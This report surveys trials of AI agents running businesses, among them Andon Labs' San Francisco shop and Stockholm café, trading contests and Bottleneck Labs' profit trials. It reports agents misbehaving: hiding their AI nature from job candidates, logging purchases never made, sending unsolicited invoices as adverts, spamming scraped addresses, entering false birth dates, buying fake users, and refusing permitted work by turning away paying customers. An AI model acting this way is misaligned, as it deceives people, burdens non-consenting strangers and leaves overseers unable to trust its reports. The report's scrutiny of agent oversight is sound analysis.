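The best agents in CEO-Bench wrote programs to forecast their cash. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its customers by subscription plan and when they joined, then counted how many in each group had cancelled when their last bill came. Among its early customers, 71% on one plan had left, compared with 3% on another. It applied these rates to the bills due the following week to estimate its income. Fable 5 made similar forecasts for several levels of customer loss and kept testing new prices and spending plans late into the run. Opus 4.7 settled much earlier on cutting costs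 and waiting.

In CoffeeBench, Astra wrote a script that accepted any offer above a minimum price, paid the bills that were due and listed unsold stock for sale. In the run that Sugiura and colleagues analysed, Astra issued over half of its commands through this script. At their lowest reasoning setting, Astra and Sonnet 5.5 stopped writing scripts, and Astra's average income fell to $4,538 and Sonnet 5.5's to $3,705. The lack of scripts may not be the main reason for these falls, because less reasoning could also have harmed every other decision.

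Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier to see whether agents bargained better with practice. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that the agent pushed the price down over the year. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most.

In EnterpriseArena, human players differed from the AI agents in regularly closing the books, which made up 94% of their actions. They tried to raise money only occasionally, when conditions were good. They raised an average of $207 million, against $92 million for Qwen3.5-9B, which tried about four times as often. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and went bankrupt in every run. The larger Qwen3.5-397B made many forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until its cash was nearly gone.

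### What simulated markets leave out

These tests use language models or formulas to simulate the people an agent deals with. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play suppliers, because an agent may persuade it with promises that a real company would ignore. Fan and colleagues combined the two methods, so that a program sets every price and concession and a language model only puts them into words. About a quarter of the suppliers in their simulation are fraudulent. Sol earned the most money but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud, a weakness that could matter more in a market with more dishonest sellers.

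Formulas make results easier to reproduce, but they also limit how realistic a simulated business can be. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality score, so an agent can spend money to raise the score but can't invent a feature that people want. The simulation also omits fundraising, security and legal compliance. RetailBench has no rival shops, staff or promotions, and its suppliers don't bargain. Pan and colleagues include more of these pressures. Their agents need permits to enter some markets, face changing tariffs and competitors' price cuts, and must answer buyers' questions accurately.

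Such omissions can make a simulation easier or harder than a real business. A customer who follows a formula will never forge a board resolution to get free snacks, as a journalist at *The Wall Street Journal* did, or point out that the fridge next door has the same drink for free.

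## 2026: a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and put an AI agent in charge of each. In its launch announcement for the shop, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company said that running vending machines had become too easy for the best models. The new agents also had to hire and supervise people. The shop had not made a profit by August, nor had the café by November.

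### Luna and Mona

The shop is called Andon Market and its agent is called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave the agent $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna also has email, a phone line and access to security cameras. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna chose the concept, stock and prices, and hired a muralist to paint its logo. The shelves hold candles, art prints, games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI. Sherwood News reports that the shop also stocks tungsten cubes.

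Mona, the café's agent, runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. It sends the baristas instructions on Slack, and customers can ask it questions through a telephone handset.

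| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| City | San Francisco | Stockholm |
| Agent and model | Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mona, Gemini (reportedly 3.1 Pro) |
| Starting money | $100,000 | Over $21,000 |
| Physical work | Two shop workers at first | Baristas |
| Latest known position | $61,186 in the bank in August | Under ten purchases on most days in November |

The two businesses differ in nearly everything, so their results can't show whether Claude or Gemini is the better manager.

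Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of small decisions a day, mostly without human input. They cover supplier emails, prices, orders, shifts, website updates and social media. The post was a reply to someone who had asked for logs separating the AI's decisions from people's. An agent's own description is a poor substitute for those logs, since agents in Andon Labs' earlier trials invented colleagues, meetings and software.

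### The shop's bank balance

Luna had spent about $13,000 by late April, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME's reporting, reports that the account held $100,000 when the project started in March and $61,186 five months later, an average fall of about $7,800 a month. At this rate the remaining money would last about eight more months, but the lease has about two and a half years left.

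The fall in the balance doesn't measure the shop's loss, because some of the money went into stock that Luna could still sell and it is unclear which bills are paid from the account. The rent is reportedly $7,500 a month, so five months would come to $37,500, almost the entire fall. The shop's website lists 56 opening hours a week. Staffing the counter with one person for those hours at, say, $20 an hour would cost about $4,900 a month, or more than $19,000 over the first four months of trading.

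If Luna's account paid both the rent and these wages, sales must have brought in at least $18,000, plus whatever the agent spent on stock, fittings and the mural. If Andon Labs paid some of these bills from another account, the shop lost more than its balance suggests. Readers would need the shop's revenue and wage bill to tell which happened and to judge Luna's performance.

Some of the agent's purchases were plainly poor, most visibly the excess candles in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks lenient management and weak commercial judgement may both have contributed to the losses. He expects future models to improve if developers train them on more business tasks.

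### The café's takings from May to November

The Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, said the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April. Less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000. The headline of Landymore's article that month described Gemini as "inexorably" driving the café out of business, but three days later PYMNTS celebrated the café's first two weeks in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

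It was too early to draw either conclusion. Much of the money had gone on one-off set-up costs, which any new café has. Landymore blames needless supplies for the loss of over three-quarters of the budget, but the purchases he lists are too cheap to explain it. Even at ten cents each, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves would cost only $900.

Mona's November figures are much worse. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. The $5,700 from the first few weeks works out at roughly $230 a day or more. Nine sales would have to average about $25 each to match that.

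If nine customers spend $8 each and the model costs $72, the café has nothing left for beans, rent or the barista, whose eight-hour shift at $20 an hour would cost $160. For the same $72, a human manager on that wage could work for more than three and a half hours, which might be enough for a café with nine customers. After its first office shop, Anthropic had suggested that AI managers might only need to match people at a lower cost, but on a quiet day at the café the lower cost is also in doubt.

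Set-up costs can't explain a loss seven months after opening. But Mona may not have caused all of the decline, because November is a bad time for outdoor seating in Stockholm and the street may never have had enough passing trade. Some reports still gave the spring figures as if they were current, including InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), published on 3 November.

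### 120 eggs and no stove

In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Simon Willison (2026). When the baristas said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

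On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also told a barista to expect a nonexistent event for 150 people.

Hanna Petersson, who works on the project at Andon Labs, blames the ordering mistakes on Mona's limited context window, which makes the agent forget old orders. This explains the duplicate napkin order well but the tinned tomatoes less well, because an agent with a perfect record of its orders could still buy tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

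The Ukrainian restaurateur Artem Yatsenko, quoted by InternetUA, faulted Andon Labs for telling the AI to run a café without giving it a proper framework. Ordinary software could probably have prevented some of the mistakes. A stock list that Mona had to check before each order would have prevented the repeat purchases, and a list of kitchen equipment might have prevented the mistake with the eggs. Anthropic's office shop had improved after its agent got similar records and compulsory checks. But if Andon Labs has to foresee each mistake and write a rule against it, the company is doing part of the manager's job.

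### Suppliers and police who had not agreed to take part

The unwanted eggs cost the café little, but other errors took up the time of people outside the trial. After ordering the wrong thing, Mona often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. If a wholesaler makes $6 on an order and an employee paid $24 an hour spends 15 minutes correcting it, the wholesaler makes no profit on that order.

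Mona also applied to the Swedish police for permission to put tables outside. It could do this alone because the online form did not require BankID, the electronic ID people in Sweden use to sign in to public services. Mona included a sketch it had generated of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision and later granted the permit.

Willison called it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" who have not opted in. He compared the café to the AI Village, a project whose agents sent the programmer Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you email in 2025. He considered wasting the time of suppliers and police officers much worse. He proposed having a person approve any outgoing action that affects someone else.

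Letting an agent's messages go out to real recipients has some value, because neither the simulations nor Anthropic's first office shop could show how an agent deals with a real wholesaler. People opening their first café also send in bad drawings and change their orders.

Still, a person can walk outside and look at the street, and Andon Labs knew from its own trials how readily agents make things up. The company could also require approval without ruining the experiment if it recorded every message the agent tried to send, counted the ones a reviewer blocked, and sent the rest unedited. A reviewer had already blocked an email at one of its office machines.

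Food poisoning would be a more serious harm. A researcher at KTH, Stockholm's technical university, asked who would be responsible if a customer fell ill, and warned that an AI's errors could injure people if the business isn't organised to notice them. Andon Labs' staff and the baristas currently provide much of that oversight.

### An AI as employer

Luna advertised the shop jobs on Indeed, a recruitment website, and interviewed candidates with its camera off. It did not tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch announcement. Moneywise reports that Felix Johnson, one of the two people Luna hired, told USA Today he had been wary because of AI scams.

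The people Luna hired work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protections. The company said that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone "for now". Fortune (2026) reports that the café has also passed a Swedish labour inspection. These protections do not help candidates who were rejected, or who might not have applied if they had known they would be working for an AI.

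According to Claw Times, a minor site that relays reports by NBC News and Business Insider, Luna got the staff schedule wrong the day after the grand opening and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. The site also reports that Luna saw an employee on their phone during a quiet hour in a security camera still, then tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson said this felt "dystopian". A painter who worked on the mural complained that such experiments serve only the company running them.

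### The worker late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a member of staff. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Andon Labs called this the first known case of a language model, acting as a manager, making the final decision to dismiss someone. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented it as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss.

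The press reports describe a decision that people steered at several points:

1. In spring, Luna wrote a staff handbook with an attendance policy. The handbook later disappeared from its memory.
2. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Other employees said it had told them not to worry too much about being late.
3. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to find the handbook, and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
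4. Luna noticed how often the worker had been late and proposed a formal warning.
5. Andon Labs told Luna that its staff had already spoken formally to the worker in person, without success.
6. Luna recommended dismissal.
7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes the last step differently, saying that Luna went through the termination process and informed the staff. Both versions may be true, because Luna could have written the messages even though only Andon Labs, as the legal employer, could end the contract.

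Barmann thought the humans seemed to have led Luna to its decision, and the sequence of events supports him. Asking whether someone is "still a good fit" hints at the answer, and Andon Labs' reply in the fifth step removed the milder option Luna had just proposed. Andon Labs' agents had also often given in to whoever was talking to them. This doesn't make the dismissal unfair, since the worker was late for about three-quarters of their shifts, but "final decision" overstates Luna's contribution. Andon Labs could learn more by giving the model the same attendance records many times, with and without the hints, and counting how often it recommends dismissal.

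Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the case does not show AI managers to be more ruthless. He is more worried about later models. He told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Newer agents in his company's simulations broke agreements and withheld refunds, which gives him some reason to worry, although the agent in the shop was too lenient.

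Luna had other problems as a supervisor besides leniency. When the same worker asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker was about to leave the shop unattended. After the dismissal, it too hastily recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting".

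### Advisers, baristas and newspaper readers

Andon Labs supplied the capital, signed the lease and employs the staff, although the shop's website calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner". Lukas Petersson told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise, citing the same newspaper, reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. Luna can also consult a board of advisers at the company about broken tools or strategy questions.

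The employees contributed judgement as well as labour. At the café, the baristas knew that eggs explode in a high-speed oven, and they decided what to serve when the bread had not arrived. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Johnson and other attendants at the shop greeting customers, restocking shelves and making the place feel human. If a customer buys a candle after a pleasant chat with Johnson, the sale counts in Luna's results even though Johnson helped to make it.

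News coverage brought in customers that an ordinary new shop would not have had. The New York Times put Andon Market on its front page in April, and the shop advertises this on its website alongside reports by USA Today, NBC News and a local television station. In Stockholm, the handset and the Hall of Shame gave people a reason to visit besides the coffee. Business Today (2026) wrote in April that most of the café's customers did not know an AI managed it, but many would surely have noticed the handset.

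If curiosity brought in many of the early customers, sales should have fallen once they had seen the place. The café's figures fit this, though a poor location or the time of year could have had the same effect. A fairer test of Luna's and Mona's commercial skill would keep the AI secret, so that people came only for the goods. But that would mean hiding the experiment from customers and perhaps from staff, which would strengthen Willison's objection about consent.

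The dismissal and the café's orders revealed problems that the simulations had missed, so Barmann's view that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs is unfair to the research. But the shop does bring publicity, and a company that sells AI testing might consider a $38,814 loss a reasonable price for a front-page story. It can keep an unprofitable shop open for as long as the attention is worth the money, so the shop's survival is weak evidence that Luna can run it.

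### Could people run the vending machine better?

In June 2026, while both new businesses were struggling, Lukas Petersson told Fortune that people could hardly run the office vending machine better than the AI did. He may be right about that machine. Anthropic's office shop had been making steady profits since the previous autumn, and a small shop in one office has limited sales. If the most it could earn were $600 a month, for example, and the agent already earned $550, an excellent human manager could add only $50.

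But in that case the machine's limits would explain the close result, which would not show that the agent could match a person in a business with more room for good and bad decisions. In Vending-Bench 2, the best average balance that June was about a sixth of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. The shop and the café could also go wrong in more ways than a fridge of snacks, and their agents made many mistakes.

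The remark also compares a person with an agent that had plenty of human help, and nobody has published results for a person running the shop under the same conditions. Andon Labs could test the comparison by having a person and an agent manage the same machine in alternate months, with the same budget and the same paid help, and recording all the hours other people worked.

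## 2025 and 2026: agents told to earn money in open markets

Luna and Mona could draw customers from passers-by and newspaper readers. Other trials gave agents real money but no shop, and no office staff to sell snacks to. A few of the agents that traded on an exchange made money. They did not need to find customers, because there is nearly always someone to trade with. Agents that had to find buyers mostly sold nothing, and none of their businesses covered its costs.

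### Two and a half weeks of leveraged trading

In October and early November 2025, the AI company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max came first with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model made a small profit. The other four lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than half of its stake.

The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and allow leverage, which means taking a position much larger than the stake. At ten times leverage, $10,000 controls $100,000 worth of coins. A 3% rise in the price earns $3,000, or 30% of the stake, and a 10% fall wipes the stake out. A model that always bets on rising prices will therefore look skilled or inept over a fortnight depending on the market.

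Fees also grow with the size of the position. If an exchange charges 0.05% to open a position and 0.05% to close it, each complete trade at ten times leverage costs 1% of the stake, or $100 on a stake of $10,000. A model that made two such trades a day for 17 days would pay about a third of its money in fees.

Luck alone could produce results like those in the contest. If a coin's price typically moves by 3% a day, random moves over 17 days add up to about 12% (3% times the square root of 17), or about 60% of the stake at five times leverage. A model with no skill could easily gain 22% or lose half. If each of six such models had a one in three chance of finishing ahead, two would do so on average.

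A longer contest would help, but it would take about four years of results to distinguish even a good strategy from luck. Most investors consider a strategy good if its average yearly gain is as large as its typical yearly swing. More leverage wouldn't reduce the time needed, because it increases gains and swings equally. Running many copies of each model would show how much its decisions vary, but they would all still trade in the same rising or falling market.

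### Bargaining for 69 colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that, unlike trading on an exchange, relied almost entirely on persuasion. The company ran it for a week in December 2025 for 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what prices they had in mind. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, and the employees could not step in or approve a deal.

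Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one version, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not learn which until they had rated the results. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. After the deals were made, people exchanged the goods in person.

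In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that these estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices or sales.

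People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, though 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus.

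Another colleague paid the extra $2.68. The deals could still benefit both sides. If a seller values a lamp at $5 and a buyer values it at $25, they gain $20 between them at any price in that range, and bargaining only divides the gain. But Anthropic had recruited the buyers and given them money to spend, so no agent had to find buyers among strangers.

### One day with an existing app

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a trial in which an agent did have to find strangers. For 24 hours in summer 2026, the company put an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, a toilet diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The app was already in Apple's App Store and had 61 users. The agent had $350, a Mac with administrator rights, full access to the app's code and no limit on inference.

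As 褚 reports in *GPT-5.6当老板* (2026), Bottleneck Labs told the agent that the company would close for good unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly, and that unspent money would count for nothing. The scaffold regularly sent the agent messages telling it to continue.

The agent first checked the company's cash, users and subscriptions, and made several useful changes to the code. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Bot detectors kept it from posting on sites such as Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying advertising from Apple or Meta. For three hours it did nothing because the browser had used up the computer's memory and the agent had not detected the problem.

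As the deadline approached, the agent paid an app-testing service $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for buying GutCheck. It also sent many emails to people who had signed up to test the app, and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, finally making the app free.

For its most honest attempt at marketing, the agent relied on a volunteer, Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for patients. It asked him whether it could promote the app on the group's forum, and he agreed. When a bot check blocked the post, the agent asked Roberts to post it instead, and he agreed again.

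GutCheck gained five users and no revenue. Bottleneck Labs reports a loss of $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, so the rest was presumably the cost of inference. The agent bought users partly because its instructions made survival depend on user numbers and made the money worthless after the deadline, though they did not require it to pay for fake demand.

### Seven agents with $300 each

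In its next trial, the company didn't give the agents an app, so they had to come up with something to sell. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), published on 5 September, describes seven agents, each running on a different model, that had 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each had $300 in a bank account, an unlocked Mac, an email address, browsing tools that could get past bot checks, and a Stripe account for taking card payments.

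| Result for all seven agents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting money | $2,100.00 |
| Money left | $1,740.20 |
| Inference cost | About $2,800 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Times their paid advertisements appeared | 76 |
| Genuine visitors to their websites | 11 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 |

The total loss was therefore almost $3,200. Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026) gives a more exact inference cost of $2,833, or about $405 per agent, which is more than the $300 each started with. One agent recorded $5 of income, which it had paid to itself.

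The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid audits of public software projects. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email provider blocked it. It then bought a subscription to a second service and sent another 113 messages before that one blocked it too. Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, so the agent used invoices as advertisements, sending 50 to people who had not ordered anything. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350.

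xAI's Grok 4.5 sold rewritten CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from threads on the forum Hacker News where people had posted that they were looking for work. One of them complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it also turned to Stripe and sent $81 in unsolicited invoices.

When Bottleneck Labs learned of the complaints, it stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. This protected the recipients, but it may also have kept the agents' revenue at zero. The Qwen agent's invoices averaged $247, and a single mistaken payment of that size would have made it the trial's top earner.

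GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours and got no reply to its first 20 messages. Most of the agents chose to keep their own loops paused most of the time. Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row. Pausing made a sale less likely but saved money, since a paused agent uses no inference.

Build Fast with AI calls the invoices a failure of specification, because nobody had told the agents not to bill strangers. This explanation has some merit, since a bare instruction to make money leaves out most of what an employer takes for granted. But even without a rule, the Qwen agent had considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". The other five agents had the same instruction and sent no such invoices.

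### Eleven visitors

The lack of revenue is weak evidence about the quality of the agents' products, because hardly anyone saw them. Faisal notes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) that about 4% of people who click on an advertisement for a human-run business buy something. If visitors to the agents' websites had bought at the same rate, there would still have been about a 64% chance (0.96^11) that none of the 11 visitors bought anything.

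Three days is also a short time for one new business. An agent that wins one customer a week on average has about a 65% chance of winning none in 72 hours. The chance that seven such agents would all win none is only about 5%, so the combined result suggests that these agents won customers more slowly than that, at least at the start. It cannot show what they would have earned in six months, when a business may have reviews, returning customers and a place in search results. There was also no comparison group of seven people given $300 and three days, and many of them might have sold nothing online either.

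The trial is better evidence about how agents behave. One agent's fifty invoices show that a leading model can act this way when told to make money. Each model had only one run, so how often it would do so is unknown.

### Fifteen businesses with an advertising budget

Andon Labs ran a larger trial from 30 November 2026 and published it within a week as *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. According to Faisal, the rules banned cold outreach (unrequested messages to potential customers), the main tactic in Bottleneck Labs' trial. The businesses also had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

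| Model | Sales in five businesses | Revenue | Mean loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first in the ranking without selling anything. Faisal says it spent only about $65 on advertising for each business. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of the businesses, and it turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that the company thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

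Astra was right in the sense that leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. But the 77-hour deadline favours that choice, because a new business often loses money on its first advertisements while it learns which ones work, and then has little time to earn that money back.

All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so the customers were probably strangers with no particular interest in AI. Fable's business producing energy reports, which builders need for permits, made four sales worth $316 and lost $134. It spent about $112 to win and serve each customer, who paid $79. Its same-day funeral programme business brought in slightly more, $338 from two sales, but had the largest loss of the 15 businesses.

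Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with 4% for a typical human-run website. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 across its five businesses, just short of its costs of about $1,710. This assumes that the extra orders would have been the same average size and cost nothing to fulfil.

These losses exclude the cost of inference, which Andon Labs did not publish. If each business had spent as much on inference as the average agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial, the 15 together would have lost about $8,800 instead of $2,742. The amount of human help is also hard to measure. Faisal writes that the rules allowed none, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it and that Neon completed tasks the other models passed to a person. Andon Labs' platform provided the agents with bank accounts, cards and web hosting.

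Neon worked independently, but it twice entered made-up birth dates in sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

### Looking for a profit from strangers

Fable's energy reports are the best-documented case here of an agent winning customers without an existing audience, but they lost money even before inference costs. Anthropic's office shop did better, but its customers were employees who had the machine in their own building.

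Polsia has far more revenue than any of these trials, but Warner reports in *did you make it ok* that most of the $1.41 million it had earned came from people paying it to run a company for them. In Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, Broca calls a company's growth story its best marketing asset and recommends posting figures such as "$4.5M ARR, 0 employees, 3 months". Such a post can attract customers to Polsia, but it does nothing for a company on the platform that sells, say, dog leads and has no buyers yet.

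In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a developer in Poland describes a smaller trial. The developer gave an agent a server, 21.5 USDC (a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit) and the job of paying for itself. After a month the balance was 22.61 USDC, a gain of about $1.11, while the server had cost about $10 a day. The developer checked the balance on the public blockchain after catching an error in a spreadsheet.

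## How much of the result was the AI's

The agent in Poland showed a gain only because someone else paid for its server. In the larger trials people contributed far more than a server, including a shop lease, sales advice and a story on the front page of The New York Times. The table shows who supplied what in six of these trials. Where nobody has named the owner of a trial's accounts, the table lists the organisation behind the trial.

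| Trial | Capital | Customers | Physical work | Payment approval | Rescue from errors | Legal standing | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Andreessen and token donors | X users and traders | None | Ayrey, later a council | Ayrey, who chose the posts | Ayrey, later a foundation | Rejected drafts |
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic staff | Andon Labs | A person, every time | Customers and Andon Labs | The two companies | Hours worked, inference cost |
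| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic staff in three cities | Andon Labs and office helpers | A person, every time | Employees | The two companies | Labour and inference costs, value of refunds |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Passers-by and news readers | Shop staff and contractors | Andon Labs, for large purchases | Staff and advisers | Andon Labs | Wage bill, log of interventions |
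| Andon Café | Andon Labs | Locals and curious visitors | Baristas | Unclear | Baristas and suppliers | Andon Labs | Full accounts |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Andon Labs | Strangers, through Google Ads | Little or none | Unclear | Unclear | Andon Labs | Inference cost, amount of human help |

No agent put up its own capital or legally owned the proceeds. Only Truth Terminal and phase two of Project Vend ended with a clear gain, and in both the money came from people who were fascinated by the AI or worked for the company that made it. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench had to find customers among strangers, and all 15 of their businesses lost money. Six trials are too few and too different to prove that the results depended on who the customers were, but they are a good reason to count customers among the things people supply to the agents.

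Some of those customers came because an AI ran the business. Euronews (2026) interviewed a student who had gone to the Stockholm café to see what one run by Mona was like. Barmann conceded that he was serving Andon Labs' interests by reporting on Luna's dismissal of a worker. Such coverage is free to a shop, so its accounts do not record it.

### Logs of what people did

When someone on the forum Hacker News asked for a log of human and AI decisions, Andon Market gave only examples in the post written in Luna's voice. It said nobody had approved that week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and that Luna had reported a broken checkout tool to its advisers. It then argued that the real question was whether Luna "owns the outcomes". Taking responsibility for an outcome doesn't show who made the decisions behind it, since a manager can accept responsibility for a loss that someone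 else caused.

A proper log would have one line for each human act, with the time, the person, the type of act and the money at stake. Incidents from the trials show what the types might be:

| What people did | Type | Effect on the business |
|---|---|---|
| Restocked the office fridge | Labour | Goods reached the customers |
| Clicked "Place Your Order" for the agent | Approval | None, if the order was sensible |
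| Blocked an email to a university | Veto | Stopped one message |
| Questioned the finances of a $1 sale | Correction | Led the agent to cancel the orders |
| Told Luna that a formal talk with a worker had failed | Steering | Removed the milder option |
| Bought a laser etching machine | Set-up | Made tungsten cubes easier to sell at a profit |

Counting the lines would be misleading. If the agent made 1,000 decisions in the month of the $1 sale and people corrected only that sale, a company could advertise the agent as 99.9% autonomous, even though the correction may have saved the business from bankruptcy.

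Human approvals can make the AI's share of the result look smaller than it was. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who complained that people still have to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. But a reviewer who approves all 200 orders has not improved any of them. The log therefore needs to record both what the agent proposed and what happened in the end, so readers can see whether the reviewer changed anything.

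The agent should not keep this log. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for the attendees, and about 25 journalists at Fortune sent it requests. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event. A log based on Vendo's notes would have included purchases it had not yet made.

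People cannot read everything the agents write. In 2025 Andon Labs monitored almost every customer conversation at its seven office machines by hand. It relied on other AI models to check the agents' reasoning and tool use. Those models were given short, overlapping stretches of the record and often could not tell whether an agent's statement was true. The founders said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they wanted to run AI-managed shops first "while monitoring every interaction". On Latent Space, they said they skim the logs, sometimes have models read them, and are probably missing some things.

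Software can record approvals and payments without anyone reading the conversations, but it would miss an employee who quietly ignores a bad instruction. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot, one of the shop's clerks said he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. If his staying there prevents a theft, neither Luna nor the log will show it.

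To learn how much an intervention was worth, someone has to find out what would have happened without it, and even a complete log doesn't record that.

### Removing or replacing a part

One way to find out how much the AI contributed is an ablation, which means running the business with everything in place, then again with one part missing. This is easy in a simulation because researchers can restart it. Andon Labs once added a line to Vending-Bench to tell the agent that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. The founders told Latent Space that the agent then behaved even worse. That line was the only change, so it is the likely cause, provided there were enough runs to rule out chance.

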